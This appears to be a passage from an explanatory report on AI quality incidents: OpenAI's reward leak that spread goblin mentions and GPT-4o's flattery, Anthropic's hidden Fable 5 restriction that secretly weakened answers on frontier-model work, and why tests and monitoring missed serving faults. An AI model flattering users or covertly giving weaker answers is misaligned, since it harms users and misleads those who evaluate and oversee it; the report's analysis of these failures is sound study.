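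This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI returned to it only after another increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It then found that the mentions came mostly from "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, so engineers had unknowingly rewarded their use.

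The habit then appeared in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The same weights produce the answers in both cases, so a change that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a later model can learn the habit by imitation. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

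OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

This diagnosis is firmer than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI compared answers to identical tasks and published the results. The problem was also easier to measure, since a program can count goblins, but deciding whether praise is excessive takes judgement about what the user deserved to hear. OpenAI has not reported a final check, which would be to train a model without the Nerdy reward and see whether the creatures disappear.

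Researchers are trying to make such diagnoses more systematic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Faults in the weights and faults in the servers

Even in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, most requests went to healthy servers. A fault in the weights, by contrast, is present in every copy of the model. The altered weights are used to produce every answer, although the flattery may not show in answers to simple factual questions, such as the boiling point of water. Comparing servers, chips or times of day doesn't reveal the fault, because the same weights are in use throughout.

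On the other hand, such a fault is easy to reproduce. Someone who read about the flattery could type a similar message and would probably get a similar reply, whichever server or batch handled it. This may be one reason OpenAI acted within days, while Anthropic needed weeks to diagnose its three overlapping faults.

A bad training update is harder to repair than a bad setting, because the fault is in the same weights as the improvements. When OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking level for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, it fixed the problem by restoring the setting on February 4. With GPT-4o, it had to go back to older weights and give up whatever HH did better. A prompt can hide a trained habit but does not remove it. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins, then published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins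 back.

Monitoring can catch a bad training update quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers. OpenAI was already tracking content flags, but it had no similar measure for flattery.

Flattery also differs from most serving faults in that people may like it. Nobody wants a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, but users in the A/B test preferred HH. Goedecke, a blogger, suspected that the complaints came mostly from engineers on Twitter and that the average ChatGPT user might enjoy the validation. He had no data, and pointed out that only OpenAI did. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, argued that using A/B tests to shape a model's personality inevitably leads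 to flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured weak and uneven preferences, which suggests that flattery is not inevitable and that the outcome depends largely on whom a company asks and what it asks them.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

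## Deliberate reductions that users were not told about

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately made the model give worse help with some requests about building frontier language models, the most capable models of their time. It did not plan to tell the users who received the weakened answers. On June 10, after fierce protests, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

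### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information that it published with the model. The passage that Ready brought to wider attention gives three examples of restricted work: pretraining pipelines (the software for the first stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

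Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic described the methods in general terms, as changes to the prompt, to the model's internal calculations or to a small set of added weights. It gave no figure for how much weaker the answers would be.

Anthropic had written that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", but *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mistakenly reports that the original version switched users to a less capable model. Users can test an older model to learn what to expect, but nobody outside Anthropic could select the weakened Fable 5 to test.

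Anthropic left the restriction out of its launch post. It promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It said the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead on those topics, and that users would always be told. The post referred readers to the system card for other safeguards, but someone who read only the post could reasonably expect a notice whenever a restriction applied.

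| Topic of the request | Launch post | System card | Notice in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Described | Described | Yes |
| Frontier model development, at launch | Omitted | Described | No |
| Frontier model development, after the reversal | Omitted | Described, in new wording | Yes |

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Sessions with the hidden restriction also involved no handover, so the performance claim was wrong for the few users affected.

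The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the original passage was replaced on June 11, but a section on the model's welfare still briefly describes the first version. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress. The prototypes suggest that it is hard to make a model worse at one subject without side effects.

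### Why Anthropic restricted the model and hid the restriction

In the system card, Anthropic said it worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical restriction would also limit developers who ignored the terms.

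After the protests, Anthropic emphasized national security more. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the restriction, which Zeff reported for WIRED in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a restriction triggers a visible notice, people can reword their request until the notice disappears, learning more about where the boundary is with each attempt. To stay effective, the restriction then has to cover many similar requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of this kind around its cybersecurity restrictions. A hidden restriction can be narrower because people get an answer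 every time and can't easily tell which requests triggered it.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard partly because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and visible safeguards take longer to get right because they have to withstand probing.

Hiding the restriction probably gave less protection than the argument about probing implies, although that argument is sound. Anthropic had announced the policy, so a rival laboratory knew to be suspicious. If it was well funded, it could run the code Fable 5 wrote and compare it with the work of other models. A graduate student with a small budget would have found this harder, but Anthropic was presumably less worried about students.

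### The case against hiding it

Many critics objected to the restriction itself, and their objections apply to an open refusal as well. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect told Zeff that Anthropic seemed to be "pulling the ladder up" behind it.

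The objections to secrecy were stronger. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 why a new training method keeps failing. If it refuses, she loses a minute and asks another model or a colleague. If it gives plausible but deliberately weak advice, she may spend a week and thousands of dollars of computing time following it, then wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. Publishing that conclusion may also mislead people who have never used Claude.

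Brown pointed out that developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic would not have told them when they triggered the restriction. He also worried that companies that test models for safety and reliability might unknowingly have measured a weakened model if their work resembled frontier development.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic did not detect these requests and hand them to a weaker model, as it did for biology. Anthropic then decided to do essentially that.

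A hidden restriction also gives users reason to doubt answers it did not affect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts Anthropic's reasons for restricting the model but thinks hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. He would rather see a visible handover in 0.3% of cases than a hidden restriction in 0.03%, because the hidden one might make people worry about 3% of their requests. He saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be far higher than 0.03%, which outsiders had no practical way to check.

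A hypothetical example shows why such worries are hard to settle. Suppose all the restricted requests come from 0.1% of organisations, which send 0.1% of the traffic, and every restricted answer is bad. Then the restriction makes 30% of their answers bad. If a tenth of all other answers are bad for ordinary reasons, the restriction causes about four in five of the bad answers these organisations receive. If they instead send 1% of the traffic, the restriction affects only 3% of their requests and causes about a quarter of their bad answers. It causes none at other organisations. Users who get a bad answer can't tell which kind of organisation they are in, though the subject of their work gives them a clue.

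Mowshowitz also points out, in partial defence, that every AI company limits some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. But such limits are normally part of the model everyone uses, so ordinary tests can measure their effects. The Fable 5 restriction switched on only for certain requests, so a test on other subjects would have missed it.

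None of the critics quoted by Goldman and Zeff gave an example of an answer that the restriction had demonstrably weakened. This is only weak evidence that the restriction did little harm, because users would have had trouble recognising such an answer.

### The reversal

Anthropic conceded that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why. It kept the restriction, but in its apps Opus 4.8 would now answer flagged requests, with a notice each time. API customers would get a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have an older model answer automatically.

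Anthropic told Zeff that the visible restriction had to be broader and would catch more harmless requests. More people would therefore lose Fable 5's help on some questions, but they would know it and could look for help elsewhere.

Mowshowitz praised the speed of the reversal and considered the matter mostly settled. Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Willison was glad the restriction would be visible but wanted Anthropic to drop it altogether.

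The hidden version was in use for three days at most. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for unrelated reasons, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Did Fable 5 contradict Anthropic's earlier denials?

Long before Fable 5, Claude users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering the quality of its models. The usual theory was that it did so to save money or to cope with busy hours. Anthropic denied this at least three times, in varying wording. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the broadest denial.

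| Date | Where | What Anthropic denied | Does Fable 5 contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 9, 2025 | Status page | Intentionally degrading quality "as a result of demand or other factors" | Yes, if it was a lasting promise |
| Sep 17, 2025 | Postmortem | Reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load | No |
| Apr 2026 | Reply reported by Nolan | Degrading models to cope with demand | No |

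The Fable 5 restriction depended on the subject of a request, not on server load, so it is compatible with the two narrower denials. It is harder to reconcile with the status page, because "other factors" can include a wish not to help competitors. Anthropic could reply that it was describing its practice in September 2025, nine months before Fable 5, and was discussing accidental faults. Willison believed that the Fable 5 restriction was the first of its kind that Anthropic had announced, which is consistent with that reply. But a customer who had taken "never" as a promise had good reason to feel misled.

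The episode also affects how much weight the other denials deserve. It showed that Anthropic could weaken selected answers without notice and was willing to do so for a reason it considered good enough. But Anthropic published the policy on launch day, before anyone had caught it. A company secretly weakening its models to save money would have little reason to disclose that it was weakening them for another purpose.

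### Do providers weaken models at busy hours?

Secretly reducing a model's quality would be technically easy. A provider could limit the model's reasoning before it answers, store its weights in a less precise format, or serve a smaller model under the same name. Each would save computing power without causing failed requests.

None of the incidents whose causes Anthropic and OpenAI have explained turned out to be secret throttling. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it isn't conclusive. Still, they have admitted to embarrassing mistakes, including some made to save time or computing power. The lower default effort in Claude Code comes closest to what users suspected, but Anthropic announced it and did not vary it with the time of day. OpenAI's decision to stop automatically moving free users to a reasoning model was also public.

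When computing power is scarce, companies can also ration it openly. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic warned that demand would be high and hard to predict. It planned to include the model in subscriptions only until June 22, then charge extra for it until there was enough capacity. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for the first week, after which they had to buy credits. A shortage therefore does not force a company to lower quality in secret, although a company that rations openly could also be throttling secretly.

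Throttling might not save much money. If a weaker setting makes each attempt 20% cheaper but users need 25% more attempts to finish a task, the total cost is the same. Throttling would still save money on simple questions, where users rarely need to try again, and on users who give up.

Answers can also get worse at busy hours without anyone intending it. Anthropic's top-k fault of August 2025, for example, varied with server load. Some users who noticed that Claude was worse at certain hours may have mistaken this fault for a deliberate reduction.

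## Why tests and monitoring missed the faults

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try the model by hand, and deploys to a small canary group. In August 2025, three faults got through all these checks.

The table lists eight causes and the incidents each contributed to. "Stated" means the company named the cause or took a step that implies it. "Likely" means the cause is inferred from how the fault worked, and a dash means there is no good evidence for it.

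| Cause | Claude servers, Aug–Sep 2025 | GPT-4o, Apr 2025 | Codex, Sep–Oct 2025 | Claude Code, Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms counted errors, not bad answers | Likely | Likely | Stated | Likely |
| Tests ran under different conditions from live use | Stated | – | Likely | Likely (deletion fault) |
| Staff used different builds | – | – | Stated | Stated (deletion fault) |
| The model repaired isolated mistakes | Stated | – | Likely | Likely (deletion fault) |
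| Privacy rules limited access to conversations | Stated | – | – | – |
| Several faults overlapped | Stated | – | Stated | Stated |
| Users' approval counted in the fault's favour | – | Stated | – | – |
| Tests were too narrow or too noisy | Stated | Stated | Likely | Stated (length limit) |

Anthropic's tests showed a small quality loss from one of the three Claude Code changes, lower reasoning effort, before its release. InfoQ's statement that the company's evaluations and internal use caught none of the three is therefore too harsh in that case.

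### Alarms that count errors

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, Palcuie describes investigating incidents as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. On New Year's Eve, internal errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5, and he asked Claude to look into them. Within seconds it found the failing image-processing code. It then read some of the failed requests, noticed one with exactly 22 images, and traced the pattern to about 200 accounts. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 that someone appeared to have created for fraud. Palcuie admits he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

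Every step of this search relied on records of failed requests, such as the type of error and the line of code that raised it. A degraded answer produces no such record, so a search for errors doesn't find it.

Companies monitor the content of conversations for some purposes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. It was not yet searching for signs of psychological distress, and such a search might have revealed the worst effects of a flattering model.

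This cause applies to almost every incident but explains little by itself. Both companies knew that error counts don't measure quality, so they also ran evaluations.

### Tests under different conditions

An evaluation measures the model together with the system that runs it. If engineers send test questions straight to a correctly configured server, they will miss a fault in the router that sends some customers' requests to a misconfigured one. Anthropic does not describe where its tests ran in August 2025, but it promised afterwards to run them continuously on "true production systems" to catch faults like the routing error.

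In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using the serving program vLLM. It scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. The same compressed weights did much better in a spot check with a different program, so the researchers suspected a bug in vLLM. A company that tested the compressed model with the second program but served it to customers with vLLM would have seen acceptable test scores and released a badly broken model.

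Tests can also differ from real use in timing. The top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, which depend on traffic. The Claude Code deletion fault required a pause of more than an hour, and automated evaluations normally run each task without such a pause.

None of this helps to explain GPT-4o, whose fault was in the weights and therefore on every server.

### The experiments that hid the deletion fault

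Software companies also rely on dogfooding, in which employees use the company's own product and notice faults. This works only if they use the same version as customers. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that external users had. After the Claude Code incidents, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

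Two unrelated experiments made the deletion fault particularly hard to reproduce. One was an internal, server-side test involving message queuing, presumably the handling of messages that arrive while the model is busy. Anthropic doesn't explain how this interfered, but the fault did more damage when a user sent a message in the middle of a tool call, so a change in message timing could have altered the symptoms.

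The other was a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Even an engineer who suspected the internal version and switched to the public one would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Putting more staff on the public build would have removed only one obstacle to noticing the fault. An employee would also have had to leave a session idle for over an hour, return to it, and send at least two messages, in a session where the display change did not suppress the fault.

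The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code separately), end-to-end tests and automated verification. A unit test could easily have confirmed that the code deleted old reasoning without revealing that it kept deleting when it should have stopped. The fault also involved Claude Code's handling of context, the API and the model's extended thinking, so a reviewer who looked at only one of these might have found nothing wrong.

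Anthropic later gave the same code changes to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. This supports the idea that earlier reviewers lacked context, but the test covered only one known bug. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

### Mistakes that the model repairs

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults of August 2025 partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the postmortem, as quoted in Willison (2025).

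Users can be right that a model has become careless even though its score on a coding evaluation has barely changed. Suppose a programming task takes 40 steps and a fault spoils 2% of steps. If one spoiled step ruined the task, the fault would ruin 55% of tasks. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten spoiled steps, the fault ruins only 8%. A coding evaluation typically records whether the finished program passes its tests, so the repaired mistakes don't count. The user sees them, waits while the model fixes them, and pays for the extra tokens.

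This explanation works best when something exposes the mistake, such as an error message from a program that won't run. It works less well for a factual question, where the model gives one answer and gets no feedback.

Even in programming, recovery is far from certain. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the same model on the same task at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder and solved the task. No fault was involved. Such differences can help as well as hurt, so they tend to cancel out over many tasks, whereas the effects of a fault mostly do not.

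### Conversations that engineers could not read

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when engineers can read a user's conversations, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback. In August 2025, these controls kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers people complained about.

Privacy rules better explain why the faults took so long to diagnose than why nobody noticed them. Even with access to every conversation, an engineer would not have known which of the millions to read. A program could also have counted the English answers that contained Thai characters without anyone reading a conversation.

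The rules also let users help by reporting conversations. OpenAI's engineers could trace reported Codex conversations to the exact hardware, and OpenAI did not mention privacy as an obstacle in any of its postmortems.

### The surge of August 29

Anthropic's three server faults caused different symptoms in different models and at different rates. Some users got bad answers while others with the same model got good ones, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

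Complaints rose sharply on August 29, 2025, the day Anthropic made a load balancing change that sent far more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The company's engineers did not immediately connect the two, and they had no clear way to match complaints to particular changes.

The change was easy to overlook. Load balancing normally affects only which machine answers a request, and all the machines are supposed to answer equally well. The change also introduced no new bug but enlarged a fault that was already 24 days old, so an engineer searching that week's code for a mistake would have been more likely to find the top-k fault or the misconfiguration behind the stray characters. On the same day, Anthropic published its notice about Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, which provided a ready explanation for at least some of the complaints.

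Palcuie warns about the opposite error. When Anthropic's servers lose their cache of intermediate results, the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude has repeatedly told him that the cause is too much traffic, when it is actually the lost cache. He thinks people make similar mistakes when they blame the latest rollout because two lines on a graph move together. On August 29, though, blaming the latest change would have been correct.

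### When users prefer the faulty version

The A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the new version, and they did. A larger test would not have helped, because it would still have measured approval. Adding users would have reduced the effect of chance on the result, which would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

No other incident fits this pattern well. Most Claude Code users stayed on the lower default effort. People often keep a default because they don't know about it, so the usage figures could be mistaken for a sign of approval.

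### How many tasks it takes to see a small drop

Anthropic's most basic criticism of itself in September 2025 was that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. A standard formula shows how severe this problem can be. To compare an old version that passes a share p₁ of tasks with a new one that passes p₂, engineers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that every task is an independent trial.

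The table applies it to a model that normally passes 70% of tasks. Anthropic has not published how much its routing fault harmed each answer, so the loss of ten percentage points per affected request is made up.

| Fault | Drop in the overall score | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 10 points on every request | 10 points | 350 |
| "3% drop", if this means percentage points | 3 points | 3,750 |
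| "3% drop", if this means 3% of the score | 2.1 points | 7,600 |
| Costs 10 points on 16% of requests | 1.6 points | 13,000 |
| Costs 10 points on 0.8% of requests | 0.08 points | 5 million |

The last two rows use the highest share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests (16%) and the original share (0.8%). The original share is 20 times smaller but requires 400 times as many tasks, because the formula squares the drop. At 0.8%, no ordinary evaluation could have found the fault from the overall score, even if it had run on the live system.

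Anthropic linked Claude Code's length limit to a 3% drop but did not specify in its postmortem what the 3% meant, so the middle rows cover both possible meanings. Coding benchmarks commonly have 500 tasks. With that many tasks per version, engineers would detect a three-point drop only about one time in six. Weeks of tests without a visible decline were therefore weak evidence that the length limit was harmless.

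Running more evaluations makes false alarms more likely. If engineers run 20 independent evaluations on an unchanged model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

### Why targeted tests need far fewer tasks

Detecting the fault takes so many tasks because a few bad answers are mixed with many good ones. Engineers can avoid this by testing each type of server separately. A fault that lowers scores by ten points on the wrong servers then takes about 350 tasks per server type to detect, whether those servers handle 16% of the traffic or 0.8%.

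Checking for something that should never happen takes even less work. At temperature zero, a server should always choose the token with the highest probability, so a single clear exception shows that something is wrong. For the deletion fault, a test could simulate an hour's pause, send several messages, and check that the model's newer reasoning is still in the request. This test needs no scoring and its result depends very little on chance, so one run could be enough.

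Such a test works only if it recreates the right conditions. Checking the top token at the wrong batch size would have missed the top-k fault. Someone also has to think of the test beforehand, which was easier for some faults than others. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that its servers could lose the top token, and OpenAI had already told its models not to flatter people. It would have taken more foresight to test for a bug that begins after a user takes a long break.

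### How noisy evaluations are

Engineers can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the results one question at a time. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of those questions.

In a typical comparison of a model with a compressed copy, about 10% of results flip. At that rate, by the same standard as before, engineers would need about 870 questions to detect a three-point drop, compared with 3,750 for separate samples. To detect a drop of 0.08 points, they would still need about 245,000 questions, even if only 2% of results flipped.

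Some flips occur even when nothing has changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings, 1.3% of the results flipped, compared with 2.7% on a different type of GPU. Accuracy barely changed in either case, and the test correctly raised no alarm.

The test did find a 0.79-point drop after the researchers stored some of the model's intermediate results in a less precise format. Chance alone would produce such strong evidence about once in 60,000 tries. The researchers write that they can confidently detect drops of 0.3%, but the evidence for this is weaker. They combined the benchmarks in three ways. For the 0.3% drop, chance alone would produce such strong evidence once in 40 tries with one method and about once in 22 with another, while the third result did not reach the usual 5% threshold. These tests also used more than 20,000 questions with a single answer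 each, which take much less computation to run than long programming tasks.

Scores for programming agents, which work through many steps and use tools, are noisier. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably make the scores steadier.

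The researchers then calculated how many complete runs of the benchmark each version needs. With the median amount of noise, a five-point difference takes two runs to detect, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per version.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a similar problem on four research tasks, such as estimating the distances of galaxies. Differences between setups explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and the other 53.9% came from differences between repeated runs of the same setup. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) points out that machine learning researchers have long known that changing only the random seed can change a result.

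A single task can make one setup look better than another. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one setup scored 0.054 higher than another across five tasks and 0.300 higher on one of them. If the overall score is a plain average, that task contributed 0.060 to the lead, so the setup was slightly behind on the other four combined. After three more runs of each setup, the author concluded that the original lead did not show a real difference.

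The computers that run a test also add noise to its scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which a model works on a computer through text commands. The experiments kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits.

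The strict limits shut down programs that briefly used too much memory, but Segato found that avoiding these crashes explained only part of the gain. Generous limits also let the model install large software packages and solve some tasks in ways that the strict limits ruled out. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Segato advises scepticism about differences under three points unless both tests used the same documented setup. He adds that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of API delays, though Anthropic has not measured this formally. A customer who tests Claude at noon and again at midnight could therefore find a difference unrelated to the quality of the model's answers.

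Benchmark tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken. If the model fails the broken tasks no matter what it writes, a three-point drop on the sound tasks lowers the total score by only 2.1 points.

### Did the companies ignore the warnings?

A rival explanation is that the companies had enough evidence and did not act on it. This fits GPT-4o well, because OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had an earlier warning in March 2025, when they received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages, and OpenAI released the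 update in April.

Anthropic knew in advance that lowering the default effort in Claude Code would reduce quality, and users soon complained, but it took almost five weeks to restore the old default. OpenAI took no action when it first measured its model's habit of using the word "goblin", which was reasonable because the word was harmless.

The deletion fault doesn't fit this explanation well. Engineers who were looking for its cause needed more than a week to find it. The fault also made idle sessions more expensive, which gave Anthropic a financial reason to fix it. That would be true even if, as a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected, Anthropic had wanted to cut the cost of those sessions and used shorter delays as an excuse.

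During the routing fault, users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its explanation that the reports looked like normal variation is believable for the period when 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers. But it had much stronger evidence after the surge on August 29, and it deployed a fix six days later. OpenAI took longer over Codex, announcing its investigation more than five weeks after complaints increased around September 15.

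All these warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt that a new model was slightly off before a release that went well. If this happened often, overruling the testers in April was a more ordinary decision than it now seems.

OpenAI should not have given its good test results much weight against its testers' concerns. The testers were worried about the model's manner, and OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery, so the model could have scored well on every test whether or not the testers were right.

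## What user complaints can and cannot show

Users noticed most of these faults before the companies did, but they could rarely tell what was wrong. They also complained at times when nobody found a fault.

### From complaints to a diagnosis

A company with millions of users gets complaints about quality every day. In August 2025, reports of bad answers from Claude became more frequent and persisted, so Anthropic opened its investigation late that month.

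A made-up example shows why the early reports didn't stand out. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and about 1,000 of them complain in an ordinary week, give or take 100. If a fault ruins the answers for 0.8% of users and one in twenty of those users complains, it adds 40 complaints, which is within the normal variation. If the fault spreads to 16% of users, it adds 800 complaints and nearly doubles the total.

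One specific report can be more useful than a surge of complaints. In April 2026, Anthropic credited its repairs to people who had used Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. OpenAI accepted a fix for the missing library paths in Codex one day after an outside developer explained the cause. By then, the fault was more than three months old.

The table shows how long each fault lasted before the company began to investigate, and before it made the main repair.

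| Fault | Began | Time to investigation | Time to main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Apr 24, 2025 | Within 3 days | About 5 days |
| Claude routing fault | Aug 5, 2025 | 3 to 4 weeks | 30 days |
| Stray characters, Sonnet 4 | Aug 25, 2025 | Within a week | 8 days |
| Top-k fault, Haiku 3.5 | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | Within a week | About 10 days |
| Codex decline | About Sep 15, 2025 | More than 5 weeks | Partly repaired after 6 to 7 weeks |
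| Codex library paths | Early Oct 2025 | About 14 weeks | About 14 weeks |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Within days | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Already under way | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limit | Apr 16, 2026 | Already under way | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but starting early did not guarantee a quick repair. At first, the company could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The length limit lasted only four days, probably because the investigation was already under way when the limit took effect.

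### The audit of Claude Code

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying her team had "data mined months of logs" to find out why. Claude wrote the resulting report using the logs of Ben Vanik, a colleague of Laurenzo's. Vanik (2026) posted a version titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

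Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer. The audit covered 6,852 of these files, from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls (file reads, edits and other commands) and 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking. Claude Code had begun to hide the thinking in March, so 10,725 of the blocks contained no text. But each block still had a signature, a coded string that tends to be longer when the thinking is longer. The correlation between the two lengths was 0.97 in the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, so the audit used the signatures to estimate the length of the hidden thinking.

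By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The model's behaviour changed too:

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
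| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to Laurenzo that hiding the thinking did not shorten it. The audit's figures support him. The estimated length of the thinking was about 600 characters after Claude Code hid all of it, slightly more than just before. But his objection doesn't explain the much larger fall in length in February, when the thinking was still visible.

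### What the postmortem confirmed

Anthropic's April 23 postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had got worse. InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the audit closely matched the three causes Anthropic had found, although the postmortem did not verify every claim.

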